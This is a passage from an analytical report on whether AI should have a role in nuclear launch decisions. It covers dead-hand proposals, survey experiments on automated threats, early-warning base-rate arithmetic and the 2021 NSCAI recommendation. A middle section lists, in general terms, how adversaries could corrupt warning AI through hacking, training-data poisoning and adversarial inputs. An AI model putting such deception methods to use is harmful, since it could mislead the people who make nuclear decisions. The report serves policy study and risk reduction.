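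He also argued that critics expected AI to be perfect but did not expect this of people, who make mistakes under stress and defer to their group. Several layers of safeguards had kept the United States from having nuclear accidents, he wrote, and an AI system would need them too. He expected AI's limitations to disappear, perhaps within ten years, and compared the likely pace to that of the Apollo programme. In his view, Russia and China would not hold back on moral grounds, and competition with them might force the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders had ruled out.

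The point about human error is fair, but it creates a problem for the proposal because safeguards take time, and automation was meant to save time. The safeguards that worked in June 1980 were telephone calls to NORAD and people who noticed that the displays made no sense. Software could do some of that checking in seconds, for example by comparing a warning with the raw sensor data. Lowther did not explain which of the other safeguards he would keep. He also did not address O'Brien's claims about glide vehicles and submarines, beyond saying that he disagreed with arms-control advocates who thought the new weapons posed no substantial threat.

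### Threats that a machine would carry out

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to guarantee retaliation. An article in War on the Rocks connects another argument for it, unrelated to speed, with the strategist Thomas Schelling's "little black box", a device that would respond automatically to whatever the enemy did. A more automatic box gives the enemy less reason to test the owner's nerve.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this logic to threats made for aggressive purposes. If a nuclear-armed state threatens another over a third country, the threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The prospect of retaliation doesn't affect a computer's decision unless someone has programmed it to. A leader who gives the launch decision to a computer is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of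 the window, so that the other driver has to swerve.

They tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO's missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is switched on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether Britain should help to cross it.

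In the first experiment, each person read only one of these two threats, and the automated version stated that a computer would make the final decision. The second experiment left out that statement to make the test harder. Few members of parliament (MPs) took part in the third, so each read both versions, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the threat under Putin's control.

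| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for crossing the red line | Belief that Russia would launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
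| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, puts the effect on the public's belief at over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000. The 13-point figure is probably from the second experiment.

The result for MPs does not fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to make people back down by making the threat more believable. The MPs were more inclined to back down, but they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and did not want to gamble, or may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them an easier excuse to offer voters. Either is possible, but the experiment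 tested neither. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited" because the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable.

Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. Respondents first read a version in which Putin only warned NATO vaguely against intervening, and then read about a nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz reported in *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, that MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning and 38.5% after an explicit threat under Putin's control. Automation added about half a point to that. A leader can therefore get most of the credibility from an explicit threat, without giving up any control.

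The scenario also assumed that the other side would believe the machine exists and is on, but convincing them is the hardest step. No government would hand over the source code, and if automated threats work, governments have a reason to bluff about them. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a modest chance that the claim is true may worry an opponent enough for the threat to work. They do not recommend building such a system and expect most leaders to be unwilling to give up control.

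Still, they identify a gap in the usual answer to Lowther and McGiffin, which is that secure submarines remove the need for a fast response. Even a state with an excellent second-strike force might be tempted, if it were losing a conventional war, to make credible a threat that others would otherwise doubt.

### What remained in dispute after 2019

None of the officials and experts who answered Lowther and McGiffin in 2019 supported letting a machine order a launch, but they disagreed with them much less about using AI elsewhere in the system. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) rejected a dead hand but took the gaps in the network seriously, and complained that jokes about *The Terminator* had replaced a serious debate. They used public sources to identify 99 systems in the American nuclear command, control and communications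 network. Experts they interviewed thought that about 39% of these could plausibly use deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. If the same share held for the whole network, which by the highest estimate has 240 systems, the total would be more than 90. Many of these systems do routine work such as processing radio signals. None of the designers they spoke to said they planned to use deep learning in them.

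US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has since said that it is developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" and that AI will not replace leadership. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan still wanted humans to make the launch decision, even though he expected AI to equal or surpass people at more and more national security tasks. His objection therefore no longer depended on the technology being immature. He also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with STRATCOM's account, unless he did not mean to include decision-support tools.

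The disagreement about time was never resolved. Neither O'Brien nor Lowther and McGiffin compared how long the old and new missiles would take to fly the same route. In March 2024, War on the Rocks published another article by Lowther and McGiffin, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

The reply that survivable forces make speed unnecessary also depends on those forces staying survivable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the more confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. But it warns that AI could undermine that confidence. Sensors on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect passing submarines, and drones could track mobile missile launchers, including the kind that Lowther and McGiffin had suggested as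 an alternative to automation. A government that thought its submarines were no longer hidden would have a much stronger reason to want a fast response.

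## What did experts ask for between 2017 and 2022, and on what grounds?

Few experts who wrote about AI and nuclear weapons in these years asked for a ban. None of the main think-tank studies supported letting a machine order a launch, but most discussed the idea only briefly. The experts worried more that AI would mislead the people who decide, and several hoped it could make false alarms rarer. The proposal closest to the 2022 pledges was an agreement among nuclear powers to keep humans in control of every launch decision. It appeared in January 2021, in a list of options that its authors said they were not specifically advocating.

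### No nuclear attacks to learn from

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) treats the lack of real data as one of two main obstacles to using AI for decisions about nuclear war. There has never been a nuclear exchange for a machine-learning system to learn from, though Geist and Lohn pointed out that people have no real data on nuclear war either. They wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and drew on three workshops that it held with nuclear and AI specialists in May and June 2017.

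Software can learn to recognise missile launches from test launches, but there is no comparable data for predicting whether a government is about to attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that there is "zero actual data" on which signs would reliably precede a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Analysts could write rules for the software, but they may not know the signs themselves. A learning system could at best detect that an adversary was doing something unusual. A country preparing to strike first may look much like one that expects to be struck and is getting ready to launch under attack.

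The Soviet Union tried to predict an attack with a KGB computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The program tracked the balance of American and Soviet strength to tell Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that fitted what the leaders already believed about American intentions, so the program's assessments reinforced the fear that had shaped its data. In 1983, Moscow reportedly put some forces on higher readiness because it suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was the start of a real attack. VRYAN had little in common with modern machine learning, but a modern system would have the same problem if officials chose its data in the same way.

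### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

Automated systems are "brittle", as Horowitz and colleagues put it, and a nuclear crisis would probably be outside the conditions their designers had in mind. Years of accurate peacetime reports might increase the danger, because leaders would come to trust a system that nobody had tested in a crisis.

The other obstacle that Geist and Lohn discuss is the enemy. Everyone who uses navigation software wants it to work, but in a nuclear confrontation each side may want the other's software to fail, and there are several ways to bring that about:

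- An attacker can hack the computers and change the incoming data, the result or what appears on the screen.
- An attacker can corrupt the training data. This doesn't necessarily require a break-in, since a state could also behave in ways that set a false precedent for the system to learn.
- An attacker can design inputs that fool a finished system. Researchers have done this by altering images so slightly that people see no difference, and they did not need access to the system they fooled.

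Horowitz and colleagues knew of no solution to the last problem in 2019, although training a system on deceptive examples helped somewhat.

A trick of this kind could start a war even if it didn't work, because an adversary might launch missiles in the belief that it would. Geist and Lohn imagine an adversary convinced that it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the other side's AI will classify as safe.

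Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, an article for the Arms Control Association, added that AI cannot assess intent or context. He argued that an analyst can use a sense of the political situation to judge whether troops are preparing to attack or merely rotating, while a machine may tend to assume the worst. Of the technical grounds, this one has held up least well. It fairly described the software of 2020, but later systems handle context much better, and software has no built-in tendency to assume the worst. Better AI would still lack data on nuclear attacks, however, and an enemy would have just as much reason to deceive it.

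### How much does an alarm prove?

Even an excellent sensor will give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. In an example with invented numbers, a sensor that checks for missiles at regular intervals has just raised an alarm. On average, an attack is under way during one check in a million. The sensor practically never misses an attack, and it gives a false alarm on one check in 10,000.

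In a million checks, there would be about one real attack and about 100 false alarms. The chance that this alarm is real is therefore about 1%:

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099

If a second sensor is added that is just as good and whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, both would give a false alarm on the same check only once in 100 million checks (10,000 × 10,000). Those checks would include about 100 real attacks, so if both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 100 in 101, or 99%.

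The 99% figure holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also set off the second, double false alarms would happen about as often as attacks, and the figure would fall to about 50%. If one in ten had a shared cause, it would fall to 9%. If the two sensors always failed together, the second would add nothing, and the figure would be 1% again.

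This is why the American rule requires two different kinds of sensor to register an attack. In November 1979, the warnings at four command posts all came from one computer, so together they were no better evidence of an attack than a single warning.

AI could make satellite and radar errors less independent without anyone noticing. If developers train the satellite and radar software on the same simulated attacks, both programs may misread the same unfamiliar event. If a single program merges all the data into one assessment, a fault in that program affects everything the president hears. An enemy who wanted to fake or hide an attack would also look for a method that worked on both sensors at once.

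The result also depends on the starting estimate of how likely an attack is. In a severe crisis, the chance that an attack is under way at any one check might be one in 1,000. A single alarm from the same sensor would then mean a 91% chance of a real attack. That conclusion is sound if the starting estimate is right, but if a program like VRYAN has inflated the estimate, a false alarm will look like almost conclusive evidence of an attack.

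*Bad Idea*, a commentary published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies a few months after the "dead hand" article, asked how confident a system should have to be before anyone relied on it for decisions about nuclear weapons. It cited a test in which Amazon's facial-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of 25,000 mugshots. Amazon replied that the test had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, while the company suggested 95% for police work. The commentary asked whether even 99% would be enough for nuclear weapons. The arithmetic above suggests that no threshold is enough by itself, because a confidence score usually reflects how well a signal fits a pattern and doesn't account for how rare attacks are.

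### Machines that react to each other

Klare also warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the sudden stock market crashes that trading algorithms have caused. In his scenario, China, Russia and the United States all automate parts of their command systems without telling each other how. One country's software misinterprets a movement of forces as the start of an attack, and other computers order preparations to retaliate. The adversary's software detects these preparations and triggers similar ones, which seem to confirm that an attack has begun.

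Very simple programs can get into such a loop. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the example of a book about flies. Its price on Amazon reached $23,698,655.93 because two sellers were using programs that each set their price as a multiple of the other's.

Two programs that misread each other could start a flash war only if they could also order the preparations, or if people approved them almost automatically. Someone who has to approve every change in alert level can stop the loop, but a promise that covers only the launch order does not require that approval.

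Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, wrote that AI could also make war more likely without directly controlling a nuclear weapon. Their main example was AI that helps one country find another's mobile missile launchers. The second country might then fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to fire first.

RAND's calculations suggested that finding the launchers would not be enough to destroy them, because they can drive away while a missile is in the air. If the missile took ten minutes to arrive, three of the large warheads carried by American submarines would be needed to cover the area one launcher could reach. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from nearby. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested verifiable agreements not to base such weapons within a certain distance of the launchers.

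Horowitz and colleagues also doubted that drones would soon make missile submarines easy to find. To sink one, an attacker has to detect, identify and track it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones have short sensing ranges, limited battery life and poor communications. To disarm a country, the attacker would have to succeed against all of its submarines at nearly the same time. But a government that believes its forces are vulnerable may raise their alert level or delegate launch authority, and these steps are dangerous even when the belief is wrong.

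### From a statement to a treaty

Few experts asked for a ban, partly because few thought a ban on military AI could work. Most participants in the last of the RAND workshops were sceptical about applying arms control to AI. Many thought it impossible, or possible only through extreme measures such as interning AI researchers. A promise about launch decisions avoids this difficulty because it restricts what a government does with its own weapons rather than the technology itself.

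The least demanding version of such a promise is a statement by one government about its own forces. CNAS described a range of these, from remarks by officials, such as General Shanahan's refusal in 2019, to formal declaratory policy, which is what a state says publicly about how it would use its weapons. CNAS argued that a government that wants human control for its own reasons need not wait until it can verify what others are doing. Its statement might also calm other states and encourage them to follow. Scharre had experience writing such rules, having led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

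In the joint version, the nuclear powers would agree to keep "positive human control" over all launch decisions. The agreement would rule out dead hands and any other automatic trigger, so that a malfunction could not lead directly to a launch. It would also give newer nuclear powers a chance to explain how they make these decisions.

CNAS acknowledged that without an automated response, a country that fears losing its leaders could be more tempted to strike first or to launch on a false alarm. Such a country might also refuse to sign the agreement, or sign and then cheat. CNAS expected cheating to do the other parties little harm, because most states would sign only if the promise already matched their practice.

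This makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also means the agreement would change little at first. Horowitz and colleagues expected the states least sure that their weapons would survive an attack to be the most willing to automate, so those states would have the most reason to stay out. The agreement could still matter later if a state signed it while it felt secure and then became less secure, because automating would then mean breaking a promise.

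CNAS also considered a ban on uncrewed aircraft, submarines and other launch platforms that carry nuclear weapons. As far as CNAS knew, no country had deployed one. The ban would cover only craft designed to return, since missiles, bombs and torpedoes have always travelled without a crew. Horowitz and colleagues had already warned that a drone on patrol might malfunction, lose contact or be taken over by hackers, with nobody on board to intervene. In 2011, an American stealth drone had crashed in Iran, which left sensitive technology in Iranian hands.

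American support seemed possible. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, had said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for bombers with a nuclear role. Russia would have been harder to persuade, because one of its air force generals had spoken in 2012 of an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. The ban would apparently not have covered the Poseidon torpedo, because it does not return after launch.

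Klare (2020) asked for much more in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*. He proposed starting with research and meetings of unofficial experts, then moving to official talks, unilateral measures, non-binding agreements and eventually treaties. He wanted the treaties to include "strict limitations" on automated decision-support systems that can "inform or initiate" major battlefield decisions. Humans would have to keep ultimate control of these systems, but he did not say what the other limits would be. A rule about everything that informs a decision could apply to most software that sorts sensor data.

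In April 2020, Klare asked Congress to oversee the military's AI projects more actively and to question whether they were worthwhile. He thought automation might enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) gradually, as part of a large modernisation programme. The Pentagon had requested $7 billion for NC3 in fiscal year 2021, and the Congressional Budget Office expected modernisation to cost $77 billion over ten years.

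Meanwhile, the Air Force was overseeing Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to collect data from sensors across the armed forces and pass it quickly to combat units. Klare expected it to also advise commanders on their best response. General John Hyten, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the project and NC3 were "intertwined", although some nuclear elements would have to stay separate. This is a good argument for oversight, because a decision aid for conventional war could end up shaping nuclear decisions without anyone breaking a promise about launch orders. Congress would at least see the budget requests.

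The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) mainly wanted governments to be more open. Its first volume, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), covered European and American views, and SIPRI planned companion volumes on East Asia and South Asia. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) then drew conclusions for policy. According to SIPRI's *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence Contribute to Nuclear Risk*, the 2020 report recommended transparency and confidence-building measures, which are steps such as exchanging information or giving notice of activities that others might misinterpret.

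Boulanin told SIPRI that the question about nuclear uses of AI was "not if, but when, how and by whom", and that the nuclear-armed states had not been open about their plans. Confidence-building measures remained popular with researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which the US State Department sponsored, proposed a set of them alongside technical ways to make AI safer.

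### Could AI make warning safer?

The experts agreed that people should decide whether to launch, and they all worried that governments would adopt AI before it was ready. They disagreed about how much AI should be involved in the steps before that decision.

| Source | Possible benefits | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn | More reliable early warning; advice on escalation, once AI has proved effective | Use before the technology is mature; deception by an enemy |
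| Horowitz and colleagues | Searching large amounts of data for anomalies; keeping communications working | Estimates of how likely an attack is |
| CSIS | Monitoring nuclear materials; defence against hackers; some decision support | Removing people from the launch decision |
| Klare | Mostly reported as the claims of advocates | Computer-assisted decisions |
| CNAS | Decision aids; tracking signs of aggression | Early warning and forecasting without enough caution or training |

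Participants in the RAND workshops were deeply split. Some opposed using algorithms in any part of a nuclear decision, and Geist and Lohn called them "Alarmists". Others thought it unrealistic to keep AI out. Younger participants seemed more comfortable with its use. Geist and Lohn expected AI to gain influence over decisions about escalation and even launch, and wanted developers to test it against people trying to deceive it. They thought the riskiest time would come just after a new capability appeared, before its users understood its limits.

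The strongest reason to use AI in warning systems is that false alarms already happen without it. Geist and Lohn argued that more reliable warning would make plans to launch on warning less dangerous. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who had rejected a dead hand in 2019, likewise saw value in AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications. Horowitz and colleagues suggested networks that repair themselves after an attack, and long-endurance drones that relay messages if satellites are lost. With better communications, a president would have less reason to fear losing contact with the forces and to rush a launch decision as a result.

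Some improvements would not need advanced AI. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov's screen displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", but the satellite had measured a flash. Horowitz and colleagues point out that displaying the word "flash" would have made it clearer that somebody still had to interpret the signal. Interpreting it would have taken extra time, which is a drawback when there are only minutes, but it would also have worked against automation bias.

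A more speculative idea was to give the adversary a copy of the AI that advises on escalation. Geist and Lohn called this "radical transparency" and thought it might make miscalculation nearly impossible, since each side could find out in advance how the other's AI would respond. They acknowledged that the adversary could use its copy to see how far it could go without provoking escalation, or to look for ways to fool the AI. More reliable warning has a similar disadvantage, because a government that feels sure it can predict escalation may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

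If AI made the sensor in the earlier example ten times better, with one false alarm in 100,000 checks, an alarm would mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 1%. Adding a second sensor of the original quality instead would raise the chance to 99% when both gave an alarm, as long as their errors were independent. AI is therefore likely to be more useful as a separate check with its own data than as a way to improve or merge existing sensors. Developers would have to design it for that purpose, and would find it hard to show that its errors were independent in conditions that nobody had yet experienced.

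Much also depends on which mistake a government fears more. Horowitz and colleagues, citing SIPRI researcher Lora Saalman, wrote that American officials worried most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack. China doubted its early-warning systems and feared a sudden American strike on its nuclear forces, and it was investing in AI partly to detect such a strike faster.

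A warning system tuned to miss no attacks will usually give more false alarms. If each of the two sensors in the example gave a false alarm on one check in 1,000, an alarm from both would mean only a 50% chance of attack, even if their errors were independent. Horowitz and colleagues expected a country to tolerate more missed warnings if it was confident that it could retaliate after a first strike. Making nuclear forces harder to destroy may therefore be the surest way to make the warning system of a country that fears a first strike safer, but the country's adversaries have little wish to help with this.

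## What did the National Security Commission on AI recommend in 2021?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, recommended that the United States promise publicly that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it press Russia, China and the other nuclear powers to make the same promise. This went further than CNAS, which described an agreement on human control of nuclear launches without specifically advocating it. The commission thought the promise would restate existing US policy. It also supported using AI in early warning and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

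### The commission and the date of its report

Congress created the commission in 2018 to advise it and the president on developing AI for national security. Most of the commission's work concerned competition with China, but the law also required it to study the risks of military AI, including "escalation dynamics", as the national security website The Cipher Brief pointed out. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who had once run CNAS, was vice chair. The 15 members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon (O'Brien, 2021, *AI panel urges US to boost tech skills amid China's rise*). According to the commission's list, congressional committees nominated 12 of the members, and two of President Trump's cabinet secretaries nominated the other three.

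Some sources date the report to January 2021 and others to March. The commission released a draft in early January and discussed it in public on January 25 and 26. It then approved the final report unanimously and submitted it to Congress and the president on March 1, according to its press release, published by Datanami as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The draft already contained the nuclear recommendation in the same words. Dastin and Dave (2021) noted in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* that the recommendations were not binding.

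Arms-control experts had asked for something similar when they met representatives of the commission on November 24, 2020, at a meeting arranged by the Arms Control Association. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, reports that the experts insisted on human control of all decisions involving nuclear weapons. They also wanted "tripwires" in command systems to block escalation that no human had approved, and talks with Russia and China about the risks. Klare wrote that all of these ideas entered the report in one form or another. They did, but this doesn't establish that the meeting was the reason, and he was writing in the association's own magazine. General Shanahan had refused to automate nuclear command more than a year before the meeting.

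The commission also received written advice from three groups concerned with the dangers of AI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) listed nuclear command among the complex systems where an AI failure could threaten national security. The groups urged "extreme care" and suggested starting with uses that reduce risk, such as detecting unusual behaviour and alerting staff.

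### The recommendation and its reasons

The commission recommended a clear public statement that decisions to authorise nuclear use "must only be made by humans, not by an AI-enabled or autonomous system". The recommendation is in the final report's fourth chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission asked the Defense Department to include the statement in its next Nuclear Posture Review (NPR), the periodic public statement of US nuclear policy, and the 2022 review did so.

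The United States would then press Russia, China and the other nuclear powers to issue similar statements. If neither Russia nor China agreed, the commission wanted a "strong international pressure campaign" to condemn them for refusing. The commission also suggested that the three countries could build the tripwires into their systems, which would have gone further than a statement because each would have had to change its software.

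The commission gave three reasons for making the statement:

- It would demonstrate that the United States was committed to using military AI responsibly.
- It would make competitors less afraid of an AI-enabled "bolt-from-the-blue" strike, meaning a surprise attack outside any crisis.
- It could encourage other countries to make the same promise.

The first reason is sound but modest, since a promise that requires no sacrifice is limited evidence of commitment. The second is weaker. A promise about who decides might reassure a rival that an American computer won't start a war by mistake, but it doesn't rule out a surprise attack ordered by the president. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in December 2020 that the United States had never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Russian and Chinese planners who fear that AI will help the United States find their mobile missiles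 would be no less afraid after the promise, because a human could still order the strike. The third reason depends on what other countries could gain from automation, and the commission's argument about that is flawed.

### Was it already US policy?

As evidence that the United States already had this policy, the commission cited the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, which states that a decision to use nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President". Since the president is human, a computer could not make the decision alone. The commission's claim is therefore mostly right, and Shanahan's refusal supports it.

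But the handbook's sentence doesn't mention AI or specify when the president must give the authorisation. Lowther and McGiffin could have argued that their automated system complied with it, because the president would have explicitly approved every response in advance. The president could also delegate the authority to others in the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service.

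The commission's wording was stricter than the handbook's in excluding AI-enabled and autonomous systems by name, but looser in allowing any human, not just the president, to make the decision. The looser requirement made the wording easier for other governments to adopt, since they don't all give launch authority to one person. But the commission didn't define a "decision to authorize", so it left open whether a president could make the decision months ahead and let a computer determine when the conditions had been met.

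The commission's approach to conventional weapons makes this gap more serious. It argued that once a human has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, a machine can complete the remaining steps without any loss of accountability. Robert Work developed this idea in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (April 2021). He counted activating an autonomous weapon as a human decision to use force, even if the weapon then selects its own targets. He considered keeping a human in or on the loop after that "discretionary, not mandatory".

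By that standard, a president who switched on a dead hand would have made the required human decision. The commission almost certainly didn't mean this, since it cited Russia's dead hand as an example of what it wanted to prevent. But it needed a stricter rule for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones, and didn't write one.

There are good reasons for a stricter rule for nuclear launches. Work gave the example of a munition that releases 40 small anti-armour weapons, each of which looks for a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Approving every attack would take 40 operators. A nuclear launch needs one decision at the top, so requiring a person to make it adds time but takes hardly any staff. A mistake would also be far worse.

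### AI in early warning

The commission limited its recommendation in a footnote. It wrote that AI "should assist" in parts of nuclear command and control, such as early warning, detecting launches, and combining data from several sensors to check a single sensor's readings. It hoped this could eliminate some false alarms.

The commission said that only humans should authorise a nuclear launch, and it supported using AI to inform them. It did not discuss software that recommends a response, so a government could adopt its statement and still give the president a list of options ranked by a computer.

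Hoping for fewer false alarms is reasonable as long as the software keeps the sensors' errors independent. The commission recommended rigorous testing of military AI in general, but the footnote includes no conditions for warning systems.

### The case against a general ban

The chapter is mostly about conventional weapons, and the commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous ones. It argued that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war as long as a human authorised their use. It also thought existing Pentagon procedures were good enough to ensure this, but saw little evidence of equivalent procedures in Russia or China.

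The commission objected to a treaty on autonomous weapons for several reasons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the weapons' code, which states would refuse to allow. Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so the treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey the law. If some American allies joined and the United States did not, American and allied forces might find it harder to fight together. The commission did not rule out narrower agreements if they became verifiable.

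Work added a humanitarian argument when the commission discussed the draft. He expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". In support, the commission cited a study of the war in Afghanistan, which found that US forces had misidentified the target in about half of the incidents in which they caused civilian casualties. This finding does not show that machines would make fewer such errors.

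Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, told Reuters that the commission's focus on competing with Russia and China would encourage arms races. An article in Just Security presenting the views of the International Committee of the Red Cross noted that almost everyone agreed on excluding autonomous nuclear weapons. For the Red Cross, the remaining question was what other limits were necessary, since the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly whom or what it will strike. It wanted strict limits on the types of weapon and where armies use them, and it wanted a human to be able to switch them off.

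Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners presented both positions to the House of Representatives on March 12. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) calls a global ban "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States" and lists the nuclear promise first among three ways to reduce the remaining risks. The commissioners also warned that facing attacks "at machine speeds" without AI would invite disaster. Lowther and McGiffin had reasoned similarly about nuclear attacks. The commissioners applied the argument to drones, cyberattacks and missile raids but not to nuclear launch, where they were more worried about accidental escalation.

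The commission applied different standards to the two agreements. It rejected a ban partly because nobody could verify compliance and Russia and China would not comply. Yet it wanted the same two countries to make a nuclear promise that it admitted "would not be verifiable".

One defence of this shows only that the United States could safely make the nuclear promise. A ban would take away weapons it wanted, while the promise would take away nothing it planned to have, so a broken promise would harm it less than a broken ban. CNAS had made a similar point about cheating. But a promise has to be believable to calm the other side, and a government that expects Russian and Chinese commitments to be empty has little reason to feel calmer after receiving one.

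The commission wanted the Pentagon and the Energy Department to work on verification. One idea was for AI-enabled weapons to keep tamper-proof records that foreign inspectors could spot-check. Such records would help little in verifying a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because there are no launches to record apart from exercises.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

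The commission's main argument for seeking promises that nobody could verify was that they could still be stabilising, because they responded to "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Countries would have less incentive to build risky command systems if they were confident that others were not building them.

The commission described an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, while in an assurance game each wants to cooperate if the other does. *Social Dilemmas*, a textbook, gives the example of two hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate. A hunter who suspects that the other has left does better to chase a rabbit, so their willingness to cooperate depends on how much they trust each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also treats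 the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt as separate games.

A reassuring statement can change what a country does in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The following payoffs are invented. Each number is the value of an outcome to one country, higher numbers are better, and the rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | 4 | 1 |
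| **Country automates** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival restrains, the country does better to restrain too (4 against 3). If the rival automates, the country does better to automate (2 against 1). Its best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that the rival restrains:

- Restraining is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average.
- Automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average.

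Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than one half. A country that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 40% would automate (2.4 against 2.2). If a public statement raised its estimate to 60%, it would choose restraint (2.8 against 2.6). The commission's argument works here because a promise can change the country's choice without making the rival's restraint certain.

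Suppose instead that a country gains more from being the only one to automate, so that this outcome is worth 5 rather than 3. Automating is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is always one point more than restraining, so the country will automate even if it is certain that its rival won't. This is a real prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint (4 each) to mutual automation (2 each), but they would need an agreement they could enforce, and they couldn't enforce a statement that nobody can verify.

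Which version is more realistic depends on the country. A country with submarines that an enemy can't find gains little from an automatic launch and risks starting a war by mistake, so 3 seems high. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders and destroy most of its missiles might put the value at 5. Horowitz and colleagues had expected the least secure states to be the most willing to automate, so the argument is most convincing for the countries that were already least likely to do so.

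The commission also didn't explain why a rival's automation should make a country want its own. A Russian dead hand would expose the United States to the risk of an accidental Russian launch, and building an American one would not reduce that risk. A government might still copy its rival for fear of falling behind. Without that fear, restraining alone would be worth more than the 2 assigned to both sides automating, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

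The commission said that the United States already reserved nuclear launch decisions for humans, but believed that Russia had once automated them. An American promise to keep these decisions with humans could therefore matter mainly through its effect on other governments.

A problem that exists even in the assurance game limits that effect. A country that automates in secret does better if its rival holds back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), so it too has a reason to make the promise, and its rival can't tell from the promise alone whether it is honest. Putting the promise in the NPR helps somewhat, because Congress and the press can then hold an administration to it. Russia and China offer less such evidence. The commission wrote that their procedures for autonomous weapons were "secret, if they exist at all".

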